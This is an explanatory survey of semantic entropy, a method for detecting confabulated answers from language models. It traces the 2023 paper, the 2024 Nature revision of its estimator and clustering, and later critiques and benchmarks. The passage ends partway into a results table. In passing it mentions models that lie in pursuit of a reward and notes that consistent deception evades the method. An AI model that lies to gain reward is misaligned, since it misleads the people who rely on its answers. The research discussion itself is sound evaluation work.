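# Semantic entropy from the 2023 paper to the Nature article and Kossen's probes

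## What the 2023 paper proposed and found

Semantic entropy measures how uncertain a language model is about the meaning of its answer to a question, rather than its wording. A high value is a sign that the answer may be wrong. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced the measure in *Semantic Uncertainty* and tested it on question answering. They had presented an earlier version at a NeurIPS workshop on machine learning safety in 2022, and the ICLR conference listed the finished paper in its top 25% in 2023. With Jannik Kossen, they reworked the idea for a 2024 article in *Nature*.

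The authors, Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar, worked together in the University of Oxford's Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning group (OATML). According to OATML's pages on the three, Gal leads the group and did early work on measuring uncertainty in neural networks. Kuhn was his doctoral student from 2021 to 2024. Farquhar, an earlier doctoral student of Gal's, joined DeepMind's safety team in 2022 and kept working with the group.

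Other researchers had trained models to predict their own mistakes, but that takes labelled examples for each task, and the predictors seemed unreliable on unfamiliar data. Semantic entropy needed no extra training, and anyone who could sample several answers from a model and see their probabilities could compute it.

### Wording and meaning

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats (Bryn Mawr College, *20 LLMs*, lecture slides, 2025). This process is called sampling. Because the draw is random, the same question can produce a different answer each time.

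One setting, the temperature, controls how much the answers vary. The model first gives each candidate token $w$ a raw score $z(w)$, and the temperature $T$ enters when the program turns scores into probabilities. In the standard form, which also appears in University of Washington's *Large Language Models*, another set of slides, the rule is

$$P_T(w) = \frac{e^{z(w)/T}}{\sum_{w'} e^{z(w')/T}}.$$

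At temperature $T=1$, the program samples from the model's unmodified probabilities. Lowering the temperature makes it pick the most likely tokens more often, and raising it makes it pick unlikely tokens more often.

Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of a whole answer. Entropy then condenses the probabilities of all possible answers into one number for how spread out they are:

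$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

If one outcome is certain, the entropy is 0. With natural logarithms, a fair coin has an entropy of 0.69 and an even four-way split has 1.39.

The obvious way to measure a model's uncertainty is to compute the entropy over the exact word sequences it might produce, called naive entropy (Kuhn and colleagues used the older name, predictive entropy). This works well when the possible outputs exclude one another, as when an image classifier assigns each picture to a single class. But different word sequences can have the same meaning, such as "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital". A model that splits its probability evenly between these two has a high naive entropy even though it has no uncertainty about the capital of France.

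Long answers also raise the entropy, even when their content is not in doubt, because every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one. In 2020, Andrey Malinin and Mark Gales proposed length-normalised entropy, which divides each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens. This corrects for length but still counts paraphrases as different answers. It was the closest competitor to semantic entropy in the 2023 tests, and Kuhn and colleagues used the same normalisation in their own method in some cases.

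### From sampled answers to an entropy over meanings

The method starts by putting the same question to the model several times, ten in most of the experiments, and keeping every sampled answer.

It then sorts the answers into meaning clusters, groups of answers that mean the same thing. Two answers share a meaning if each one, read with the question, implies the other, a test called bidirectional entailment. Implication in one direction is not enough, because "born in Paris" implies "born in France", but a person born in France may have been born in Lyon.

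To apply the test, Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a general-purpose language model much smaller than the ones under study. Their version had been further trained on labelled sentence pairs to classify entailment. The program attaches the question to each of the two answers and gives the classifier both texts, one after the other. The classifier labels the pair as entailment, neutral or contradiction. The program then swaps the order and runs the classifier again, and it puts the two answers in one cluster only if both results are entailment. The question is needed because "Paris." asserts nothing on its own, and implies "The capital of France is Paris." only when read as a reply to "What is the capital of France?"

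Ten answers make 45 possible pairs, but the program usually needs fewer comparisons because it checks each new answer against only the first member of each existing cluster. This shortcut assumes that if A means the same as B and B means the same as C, then A means the same as C. The classifier sometimes errs, so its judgments may not follow this rule, and the clusters may depend on the order in which the answers arrive. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledged the problem but noticed no trouble from it in the outputs they inspected.

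Finally, the program adds up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster, which gives a probability for each meaning, and takes the entropy of those. With $x$ for the question, $s$ for an answer and $c$ for a meaning, the definition is

$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x), \qquad p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x).$$

The paper's own example is the question about the capital of France. Suppose that a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The three answers mean different things, so clustering changes nothing, and naive and semantic entropy agree:

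$$-(0.5\ln 0.5 + 0.4\ln 0.4 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.94.$$

Now put "It's Paris" in the place of "Rome", with the same probability of 0.4. Naive entropy stays at 0.94, since there are still three sequences with the same three probabilities. But two of them now share a cluster, which holds 0.9 of the probability and leaves 0.1 for London:

$$-(0.9\ln 0.9 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.33.$$

Semantic entropy has dropped to about a third of the naive figure. (The paper's table has 0.31 and 0.16 for the two cases. These are 0.94 divided by three outcomes and 0.33 divided by two, a division that has no place in the definition.)

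Nobody can list every meaning that a real model might express, so semantic entropy has to be estimated from sampled answers. Kuhn and colleagues did this by averaging $-\log p(c \mid x)$ over the clusters they found. This average gives a rare meaning as much weight as a common one, and the group replaced it in 2024.

### The tests on OPT models

The experiments used models with 2.7, 6.7, 13 and 30 billion parameters from OPT, a family that Meta had released openly in 2022. These models are weak by 2026 standards, and the results below show how the method performed on models of that time. The headline figures come from the largest model.

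Kuhn and colleagues took about 8,000 questions from each of two datasets, TriviaQA and CoQA. The model had to answer the TriviaQA questions from memory after seeing ten worked examples. CoQA gives the model a passage and a conversation about it, and the answer to each question is in the passage. TriviaQA was much harder for the 30-billion-parameter model, which got about 51% of the questions right, compared with about 82% for CoQA.

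Besides the ten samples, the model produced one more answer to each question by searching for a likely sequence, and this was the answer marked right or wrong. An automatic rule counted it as right if its Rouge-L overlap with the reference answer exceeded 0.3. Rouge-L measures the overlap between two texts by the longest series of words that occurs in both in the same order. Kuhn and colleagues checked the rule against their own marking of 200 answers and found it accurate in 96% of cases on TriviaQA and 89% on CoQA.

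They then scored the uncertainty measures using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a measure ranks a random wrong answer as more uncertain than a random correct one. An uninformative measure scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The 2023 paper's definition of AUROC swaps "correct" and "incorrect", evidently by mistake. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) give the definition in the right order in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*.

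Semantic entropy came out ahead of length-normalised entropy on both collections, and it stayed ahead when Kuhn and colleagues changed the marking rule:

| Questions and marking rule | Answers marked correct | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, length-normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Rouge-L above 0.3 | 50.6% | 0.828 | 0.802 |
| TriviaQA, Rouge-L above 0.5 | 45.6% | 0.835 | 0.810 |
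| TriviaQA, exact match | 39.4% | 0.828 | 0.808 |
| CoQA, Rouge-L above 0.3 | 82.4% | 0.767 | 0.753 |
| CoQA, Rouge-L above 0.5 | 76.6% | 0.738 | 0.729 |
| CoQA, exact match | 64.6% | 0.675 | 0.673 |

These margins are small. Given 1,000 random pairs of TriviaQA answers, each with one right and one wrong, semantic entropy would put about 828 pairs in the right order under the main marking rule, and length-normalised entropy about 802. On CoQA the gain is 14 pairs in 1,000. It shrinks to 2 with exact matching, though Kuhn and colleagues considered that rule too strict for CoQA, where a right answer can take many forms. The gains are consistent in direction, but their size gives little reason to think that clustering by meaning transformed the detection of wrong answers in these models.

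Faulty code may be part of the explanation. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post accompanying the *Nature* article, reported bugs in the handling of tokens that had made the 2023 results "much worse than they would have been otherwise". The post has no corrected figures for the OPT models.

Semantic entropy beat another competitor, P(True), by a much wider margin on both collections. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had proposed P(True) in 2022. Its prompt contains a list of the model's own sampled answers, one proposed answer and the question of whether that answer is true. The score is the probability that the model gives to the reply "True". The comparison was uneven, because the original work used a 52-billion-parameter model and twenty examples in the prompt, while Kuhn and colleagues used models of at most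 30 billion parameters and, for lack of computing power, ten examples. Their result is therefore better evidence about P(True) on mid-sized models of 2022 than about the method in general.

The number of clusters helps explain why the method worked. On TriviaQA, ten sampled answers fell into an average of 1.89 clusters when the model's main answer was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. On CoQA the averages were 1.27 and 1.77. Counting the clusters, without using probabilities, gave an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA, close to that of length-normalised entropy. On CoQA the count gave only 0.66, and using the probabilities improved the result noticeably.

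Semantic entropy's advantage grew with model size. It also grew with the number of samples, as expected, because semantic entropy adds a new phrasing of "Paris" to an existing cluster, whereas naive entropy treats it as a new answer. But in trials with up to 20 samples on CoQA, using more than ten brought no significant improvement.

### Temperature, clustering and marking

Both semantic and length-normalised entropy worked best at a temperature of 0.5. Kuhn and colleagues explained this as a trade-off between the diversity and accuracy of the samples. At a low temperature, the samples are nearly all alike and reveal little about what else the model might have answered. Raising the temperature makes them more varied but also more often wrong. Kadavath and colleagues had earlier computed their entropy baseline at a temperature of 1.0, which on this evidence would have made it look weaker than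 it was.

The clustering was less accurate at high temperatures. Length-normalised entropy overtook semantic entropy on CoQA at these temperatures, so Kuhn and colleagues inspected 100 of the classifier's judgements at a temperature of 1.5 and found that only 61% were correct. In their main check, on 300 hand-labelled samples from each dataset, the classifier had agreed with the human labels in about 93% of cases on TriviaQA and 95% on CoQA. Many of the high-temperature answers were nonsensical strings of words from the passage, and there is no good way to decide whether two such strings mean the same thing. The method therefore depends on answers that are well-formed enough to have a meaning.

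Later work has criticised the marking rule. Santilli and colleagues compared seven ways of marking answers with human judgements of 450 samples and found that the usual form of Rouge-L favours short answers. Many uncertainty measures also vary with length, and semantic entropy may be one of them, since it uses the probabilities of whole sequences. When the marking rule and the uncertainty measure share a bias, AUROC changes for reasons unrelated to truth. Kuhn and colleagues showed that their results were robust to the choice of threshold, but this does not rule out a shared bias, because three variants of word-matching can all have the same one. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) adds that marks from word-overlap rules differ substantially from those given by language models, and that a well-chosen rule can raise a favoured method's ranking.

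*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports the most direct recheck, using two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Three people marked 200 of Mistral's answers, a sample weighted towards cases where Rouge-L and a language-model marker disagreed. With the same threshold of 0.3, Rouge-L had an agreement score of 0.142 with the human marks, compared with 0.723 for the language model. That is far worse than the 89% and 96% of 2023, but weighting the sample towards disputed cases is bound to make Rouge-L look worse, so the two checks do not directly contradict each other.

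Semantic entropy still outperformed length-normalised entropy on newer models and with a better marking method, in which a language model judged the answers. Averaged over three question collections, with no examples in the prompt, it scored 0.760 against 0.617 on Llama and 0.712 against 0.633 on Mistral. Adding five examples to the prompt narrowed the lead on Llama to 0.773 against 0.759, about the margin Kuhn and colleagues had found on CoQA. The size of the lead therefore depends heavily on the model and the prompt. The same study also found that simple statistics of answer length often did as well as semantic entropy.

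Some limits come from the method's design and would remain under any marking rule. Semantic entropy still gives weight to the probabilities of unimportant words, although merging paraphrases should reduce the effect. Kuhn and colleagues expected that summaries would first need better paraphrase detection, because it is harder to tell whether two summaries mean the same thing. They also wrote that the method does not protect against deception. It detects when a model's answers vary in meaning, so it misses a false answer that the model gives consistently.

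## How the calculation changed between the two papers

For the *Nature* article of June 2024, the Oxford group kept the overall method but replaced the entropy formula. They also changed the test for whether two answers mean the same thing, and added a variant for models whose token probabilities are unavailable. In its blog post, OATML called the new formula the main change in method and reported that it gave "much better results".

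### From an average to a weighted sum

The formula that Kuhn and colleagues printed in 2023 takes an average over the clusters, of which there are $|C|$:

$$SE(x) \approx -\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i=1}^{|C|}\log p(C_i \mid x).$$

They called it an unbiased estimator, meaning one that comes out right on average over many repetitions. The formula in OATML's *Nature* article rescales the cluster probabilities to add up to 1, then weights each cluster by its probability:

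$$SE(x) \approx -\sum_{i=1}^{|C|} P(C_i \mid x)\log P(C_i \mid x), \qquad P(C_i \mid x) = \frac{p(C_i \mid x)}{\sum_j p(C_j \mid x)}.$$

In the Paris example, the two meanings have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the weighted sum gives the true entropy of 0.33. The 2023 average gives

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}(\ln 0.9 + \ln 0.1) \approx 1.20.$$

No two-way split has an entropy that high, since the maximum is 0.69. The error also grows as the model becomes more confident:

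| Probabilities of the two meanings | True entropy | 2023 average over clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.33 | 1.20 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.06 | 2.31 |

Sampling reduces the problem, because a small sample often misses a rare meaning. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, about 35% of ten-answer samples contain only "Paris", and the 2023 score is then 0.11. But the average score over all ten-answer samples is 0.82, which is higher than for a model split evenly between two answers.

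The 2023 method worked anyway, probably because its score also rises with the number of meanings. The two formulas agree when the meanings are equally likely. The 2023 tests had already shown that the number of meaning clusters predicted errors well on TriviaQA.

OATML added that the old and new estimators should mathematically have the same expected value. That would be true of an average over sampled answers, which counts each meaning as often as the model produces it. If nine answers out of ten mean Paris and one means London, the average is $(9 \times 0.105 + 2.303)/10 \approx 0.33$. The printed formula, however, counts each meaning only once. Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, inspected the 2023 code and found that it did the same. So neither the remark about equal expected values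 nor the word "unbiased" fits the estimator that the group had used.

### Why the probabilities need rescaling

The rescaling is necessary because of length normalisation, which replaces an answer's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities. If each token in a four-token answer has probability 0.6, the answer's true probability is about 0.13, but its length-normalised value is 0.6.

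These values can add up to more than 1, so they no longer behave like probabilities. Three paraphrases at 0.6 each add up to 1.8, whose logarithm is positive, so their cluster would subtract from the uncertainty. If a rival answer has a value of 0.2, the total is 2.0. Dividing each cluster's value by that total gives 0.9 and 0.1, a proper distribution with an entropy of 0.33.

The formula in the blog post differs slightly from the one in *Nature* because it divides the values by their total outside the logarithm but not inside it. With 1.8 and 0.2, it gives −0.37, but entropy cannot be negative. The two versions differ by the logarithm of the total, so the blog's version also rises when the sampled answers have low values overall. This may help detect errors, since Aichberger and colleagues found that leaving the logarithm unscaled improved the results of every semantic entropy method they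 tried.

Rescaling makes the probabilities sum to one, but it does not justify length normalisation. OATML acknowledged that length normalisation has "little theoretical justification" and amounts to assuming that uncertainty does not depend on sentence length.

### What the new formula was worth

The results of the two Oxford papers cannot show how much the new formula helped, because the group also changed several other things. They fixed the tokenizer bugs that had lowered the 2023 results, and they tested newer models. They also raised the sampling temperature from 0.5 to 1, while sampling only from the most likely tokens.

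Aichberger and colleagues, at Johannes Kepler University Linz, compared the estimators more directly. They ran the 2023 average and a weighted sum on OPT models, with ten answers per question. Their AUROC figures for the smallest and largest models were:

| Questions | Model | 2023 average | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | OPT 2.7B | 0.781 | 0.804 |
| TriviaQA | OPT 30B | 0.817 | 0.831 |
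| CoQA | OPT 2.7B | 0.717 | 0.744 |
| CoQA | OPT 30B | 0.745 | 0.767 |
| TruthfulQA | OPT 2.7B | 0.405 | 0.846 |
| TruthfulQA | OPT 30B | 0.438 | 0.864 |

On TriviaQA and CoQA, the weighted sum gained between 0.014 and 0.027 across the four model sizes, about as much as the original method's lead over length-normalised entropy in 2023.

The large increase on TruthfulQA, a set of about 800 questions on common misconceptions, is harder to interpret. A score below 0.5 means the 2023 average tended to give wrong answers lower uncertainty than right ones. But length-normalised entropy also scored below 0.5 on three of the four models. The marking rule was also strict, requiring an answer's overlap with a true reference to exceed its overlap with a false one by 0.5. Few answers can have passed, which makes these figures less reliable than those for TriviaQA and CoQA.

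Aichberger and colleagues also objected that the 2023 paper had introduced semantic entropy "without proper theoretical grounding". Their derivation splits a model's total uncertainty into two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread of the given model's predictions, and epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing whether that model is the right one. Semantic entropy is the aleatoric part, measured over meanings. The derivation therefore supports the 2023 definition, and the only fault is in the estimator. The *Nature* article, published in the same month as this criticism, had already replaced the estimator, though OATML chose not to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

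### Counting answers when probabilities are hidden

Both formulas need token probabilities, which OpenAI did not provide for GPT-4 when the group ran its experiments. OATML therefore introduced discrete semantic entropy, which sets the probability of each meaning to its cluster's share of the sampled answers. If seven of ten answers mean Paris, two mean Rome and one means London, the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.80. The group used this variant for all its GPT-4 results and found that it performed about as well as the standard version on models that allowed both.

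One advantage of counting over the standard version is that it needs no length normalisation. A cluster's share of the sampled answers estimates how often the model expresses that meaning in any wording, including wordings that don't appear in the sample.

Entropy computed from shares is less reliable with small samples. Ten answers can produce at most 42 different scores, the highest being $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. A meaning with a probability of 0.05 is missing from about 60% of ten-answer samples and then adds nothing to the score, so the entropy is too low on average. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) gives the standard approximation for the shortfall, $(r-1)/2n$ for $r$ possible outcomes and $n$ samples. With four meanings and ten answers, the shortfall is about 0.15, though the approximation is meant for large samples.

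*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) measured this shortfall on five language models. The true entropy is unknown, so the paper used an estimate from 100 answers and their token probabilities in its place. Discrete semantic entropy from ten answers was lower than this estimate on average.

Their correction borrows from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey has missed. If many meanings appear only once in the sample, there are probably others that have not appeared at all. With $k$ meanings among $n$ answers, $f_1$ of them seen once, the basic estimate of the total number is

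$$\frac{kn}{n-f_1}.$$

Ten answers in clusters of six, two, one and one give an estimate of $4 \times 10/8 = 5$ meanings, which suggests that one is unseen. If all ten answers differ in meaning, the formula divides by zero, so McCabe and colleagues combined it with an estimate based on the similarity between answers. The corrected entropy had a lower mean squared error than the plain discrete version in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. On biomedical questions with Llama 3.1 8B, the error fell from 1.68 to 0.80.

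A low estimate does not necessarily harm error detection. AUROC depends only on how the questions rank, so it would not change if every estimate were low by the same amount. This may be why OATML could advise that about five answers are plenty. But the shortfall varies with the number of possible meanings, and McCabe and colleagues found that correcting for it improved detection. The estimated number of meanings, used alone, was among the best measures they tested.

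Token probabilities can also make a small sample more informative. In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) combined them with the counts. If the distinct answers that mean "Paris" have probabilities adding up to 0.5, then that meaning must have a probability of at least 0.5, however few times it was drawn. This bound requires the true probabilities, without length normalisation. The paper's statistical model, built on such bounds, matched the detection performance of the 2024 method with 59% as many samples.

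### Judging whether two answers mean the same

All these estimators depend on the clusters being right. In 2023, the DeBERTa classifier judged entailment between answers that were mostly short phrases. For the full-sentence answers in the 2024 article, OATML used GPT-3.5 instead. They gave it the question and two possible answers, and asked whether the first entailed the second. It had to reply with one of DeBERTa's three labels. OATML chose GPT-3.5 because its judgements agreed well with those of human raters and led to good detection of errors.

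For the claims in GPT-4's biographies, the Nature article returns to DeBERTa, which gave the better AUROC on the article's training data. DeBERTa tended to miss some genuine matches, so the article uses a looser "non-defeating" rule, under which two answers share a meaning if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This rule groups "born in Paris" with "born in France", which strict bidirectional entailment would keep apart.

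The looser rule makes the order of the answers matter more. Suppose the answers are "France", "Paris" and "Lyon", and the program compares each new answer with the first member of each cluster. If "France" comes first, both cities join its cluster, and the entropy is 0. If "Paris" comes first, "France" joins its cluster, but "Lyon" contradicts "Paris" and starts a new one, giving a discrete entropy of 0.64.

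Clustering can wrongly merge different answers or separate equivalent ones. In OATML's own experiments, the system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about what encephalitis inflames. OATML pointed out that the two differ in this context, so merging them understates the model's uncertainty.

The opposite error occurred with a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only the year. The program put them in separate clusters and flagged a likely confabulation, although the answers were compatible. Naive entropy did not flag it. The non-defeating rule would probably have merged the date with the year, since the date entails the year. It would not have helped with encephalitis, because inflammation of the brain is also inflammation of the central nervous system.

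Such errors appear fairly rare on simple questions, judging by one later figure. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits of short factual answers in which clustering by a language model was about 94% accurate. Most of the errors involved wordy refusals to answer that were wrongly split into separate clusters. OATML still recommended checking real examples before using the method in a product.

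### What all-or-nothing clusters discard

Semantic entropy would have a problem even with a perfect judge, because two answers must either share a cluster or count as entirely different. It separates "apple" from "granny smith" as strongly as it separates "apple" from "house". Nikitin and colleagues, including Kossen and Gal from the semantic entropy group, called this a "critical limitation" in *Kernel Language Entropy*, presented at NeurIPS in 2024.

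Nikitin and colleagues' alternative starts from a table of similarities between the answers, scaled so that the diagonal adds up to 1, and takes the entropy of its eigenvalues. These also add up to 1 and become more even as the answers grow less alike. For two answers with similarity $s$, the eigenvalues are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$. Unrelated answers ($s=0$) have an entropy of 0.69 and identical ones ($s=1$) have 0. At a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, so the entropy is 0.33, whereas semantic entropy could only be 0 or 0.69. They also proved that a suitable table reproduces semantic entropy exactly, so semantic entropy is a special case of their measure.

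The best version from Nikitin and colleagues had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in 72% of 60 combinations of model and dataset. For Llama 2 70B Chat on TriviaQA, it scored 0.84 and semantic entropy scored 0.77. But they used DeBERTa to form the clusters, while OATML had preferred GPT-3.5 for answers of this kind. Some of the gain may therefore come from compensating for the mistakes of a weaker clustering model.

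Longer answers make the problem worse. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, found that newer models gave longer answers to common test questions, averaging 4.1 words for Llama 3.1 8B and 4.9 for Phi-3-mini, compared with 2.3 for Llama 2 7B. Longer answers fell into more clusters. When ten answers each have their own cluster, discrete semantic entropy is always 2.30, whether the answers nearly agree or have nothing in common. It also doesn't measure how closely the answers within a cluster agree.

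Nguyen and colleagues dropped the clusters and scored each answer by its similarity to all the others, giving the closest ones the most weight. Their method beat semantic entropy on question answering, summarisation and translation. But in their tests on Llama 3.1 8B, the version of Kernel Language Entropy that had performed best in 2024 did worse than discrete semantic entropy. The case for using graded similarity is good, but no single method of using it has performed best on every model.

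Later papers change how answers are grouped. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, let each answer belong partly to several groups, which removes the dependence on order. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) also uses partial membership, to avoid overstating certainty when an answer lies near the edge of a group. Raveendran and Baskarakurukkal (2026), in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, keep the groups separate but replace the entailment test with the distance between the answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Their results are competitive, with a limited loss of performance, and the groups are easier to inspect.

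Embeddings can place answers on the same topic close together even when they contradict each other, as "born in Paris" and "born in Lyon" do. Li and Du therefore multiplied embedding similarity by an entailment score, so that two answers count as close only if both scores are high.

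## The narrower claim about confabulations and the wider tests of 2024

The 2023 paper treated semantic entropy as a general warning of wrong answers. In the *Nature* article, OATML made the narrower claim that semantic entropy detects confabulations. These are outputs that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with details that should make no difference, such as the random seed (the number that starts the random draws in sampling). The article's example is the question "What is the target of Sotorasib?" Sotorasib is a cancer drug that acts on a mutant protein, KRAS G12C. Given identical instructions, a model sometimes answers G12C, which is right, and sometimes G12D, a different mutation.

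People often use "hallucination" for almost any false output of a language model. OATML considered this unhelpful because it groups together errors with different causes. A model may repeat a common misconception that was in its training data. It may state a falsehood because training rewarded it for doing so, which the article calls lying in pursuit of a reward. It may also reason badly in a systematic way, or apply something it learned in training where it no longer holds. Errors like these can recur whatever the random seed, so the claim about confabulations does not cover them. They may also matter most. In a University of Oxford press release about the article, *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*, Farquhar said that the most dangerous AI failures are "confident and systematic".

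### From missing knowledge to high entropy

If a model has not learned the answer to a question, no single answer has most of the probability, so its samples differ in meaning and fall into several clusters, which raises the semantic entropy. High semantic entropy therefore means that the model is likely to get the question wrong.

One of OATML's examples follows this pattern closely. OATML asked LLaMA 2 Chat 70B for the function of STARD10, a protein that transports lipids. One sampled answer said the protein had a role in the cell's internal skeleton, another in genetic recombination and a third in lipid metabolism. The model's main answer gave yet another function, which was wrong.

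The argument fails when a model consistently gives the same false answer. Suppose a model has learned the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. If all ten samples repeat it, they form one cluster and the entropy is 0, the same as for ten matching correct answers.

Models can also be confidently wrong about things they have learned correctly. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, picked questions that a model answered correctly every time, then added irrelevant text to the prompt, such as a child's request for help with a school project. The model then got some of the questions wrong, and between 10% and 40% of these errors had a certainty above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. This happened with Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral models. Simhi and colleagues used the faulty 2023 estimator for semantic entropy, but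 two measures based on token probabilities gave similar results.

These errors are arbitrary in an ordinary sense, since a child's school project has no bearing on the answer. Semantic entropy can still miss them because it varies only the random seed, not the prompt. OATML suggested that a future extension could also rephrase the question.

A question with many right answers causes the opposite problem. If a model is asked to name an animal that lives in the desert, and its ten samples divide evenly among five such animals, the entropy is $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$ even though every answer is correct.

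Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, measured how much this matters. They wrote 539 questions in three versions: one with a single right answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one missing a detail needed to answer it. They tested five models, including GPT-4.1, and scored each uncertainty measure by how much accuracy improved when the model withheld its least certain answers. A score of 0 is no better than withholding answers at random, and 1 is the best possible.

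Semantic entropy scored 0.589 on the questions with one right answer and 0.429 on those with several. All 16 measures in the test scored lower on the questions with several right answers. Asking the model to state its own confidence had the largest drop, from 0.611 to 0.262. When a question was missing a detail, the models almost never asked for clarification. They chose one interpretation and answered with apparent confidence, so their uncertainty scores were lower than for ordinary wrong answers.

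### The tests on sentence-length answers

OATML tested the revised method on six models: LLaMA 2 Chat (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon Instruct (7 and 40 billion) and Mistral Instruct (7 billion). It used 400 test questions from each of five datasets. One of them, TriviaQA, was also in the 2023 tests. The others were SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages), BioASQ (life sciences), NQ-Open (real Google queries) and SVAMP (elementary-school maths problems).

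The models had to answer from memory, in one brief but complete sentence. Some datasets come with source passages, but OATML withheld them because the models made too few mistakes when they could read the answer. For each question, the program sampled ten answers to compute the entropy and one more at a low temperature of 0.1. GPT-4 compared that last answer with the reference answer and marked it right or wrong.

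The baselines again included naive entropy and P(True). The new one was embedding regression, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's hidden state whether its answer will be correct. The hidden state is the list of numbers the model computes internally before it produces a token. Unlike semantic entropy, embedding regression needs training questions with known answers, and each dataset also supplied 400 of those.

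Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790. P(True) scored 0.698, naive entropy 0.691 and embedding regression 0.687. Semantic entropy's average stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across the model families and sizes.

Semantic entropy beat naive entropy by 0.099, nearly four times the 0.026 that Kuhn and colleagues had found on TriviaQA. The baseline was essentially the same, since OATML also normalised naive entropy for length. Part of the increase probably comes from the longer answers, because there are many more ways to express one meaning in a full sentence than in a short phrase. The better estimator and the bug fixes may account for some of the rest.

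Embedding regression did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than its test questions. OATML stressed this result because a warning of errors is most useful on unfamiliar questions. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, and OATML wrote that it might become more competitive for very capable models.

The article also introduced rejection accuracy, a measure closer to how someone might use the method. It is the share of correct answers among those that remain after the model refuses its most uncertain questions. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, then refuses the 20 with the highest entropy. If 15 of those 20 answers would have been wrong, 55 of the remaining 80 are right, and accuracy rises from 60% to 69%. The gain comes entirely from refusing questions, including five the model would have answered correctly. OATML summarised the accuracy at every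 possible cut-off as the area under a curve, and semantic entropy scored highest on this measure too.

### Checking biographies claim by claim

A biography makes many claims, so two versions may agree on some and differ on others. Regenerating each sentence does not help much, because one version may discuss the person's family while another describes their career. The entropy would then reflect uncertainty about what to mention next.

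OATML therefore turned each claim back into questions. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. They contained 150 factual claims, and the researchers judged 45 of them false. The procedure for scoring a claim was as follows:

1. A language model splits the biography into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions to which the claim could be an answer.
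3. GPT-4 answers each question three times, in as few words as possible.
4. The program groups the three new answers and the original claim by meaning, and computes discrete semantic entropy.
5. The average over the six questions is the claim's score.

Take the claim that a footballer was born in Leeds, with the question "Where was he born?" If GPT-4 answers "Leeds" twice and "York" once, the original claim makes it three to one for Leeds:

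$$-(0.75\ln 0.75 + 0.25\ln 0.25) \approx 0.56.$$

If all four places differ, the entropy is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. If four of the six questions give 0, one gives 0.56 and one gives 1.39, the claim's score is about 0.33.

The entropy depends only on the sizes of the groups. If GPT-4 answers "York" all three times, the split is again three to one and the score is again 0.56, although every new answer contradicts the claim. The score reflects disagreement among the answers, but not whether the claim is the one that differs from the rest.

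GPT-4 often declined to answer, which the other models rarely did. If more than half of the answers to a question contained a phrase such as "not available" or "unknown", the program gave that question the maximum entropy. The questions were the main source of error because they sometimes missed obvious aspects of a claim. The procedure also takes a lot of computation, since it requires 18 new answers per claim, or nearly 130 for an average biography in the set.

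Semantic entropy scored higher than two other methods on both AUROC and the area under the rejection curve. One was a version of P(True), and the other asked GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. But P(True) was slightly more accurate once the system had rejected the most suspicious 20% of claims. That 20% was 30 claims, and 45 claims were false in total, so anyone who wanted to remove most of the errors would have to reject enough claims to reach the range where P(True) was slightly better. With only 21 biographies, a small difference in either direction means little. OATML could not run naive entropy or embedding regression here because it lacked access to GPT-4's token probabilities and hidden states.

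### Independent tests on newer models

Later results have been less favourable. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared 16 detection methods on 17 datasets, using the same generated answers for every method and GPT-4o-mini to mark them. These are their average AUROC scores on eight question-answering datasets:

| Model | Semantic entropy | Length-normalised entropy | Self-evaluation | SAPLMA |
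|---|---|---|---|---|
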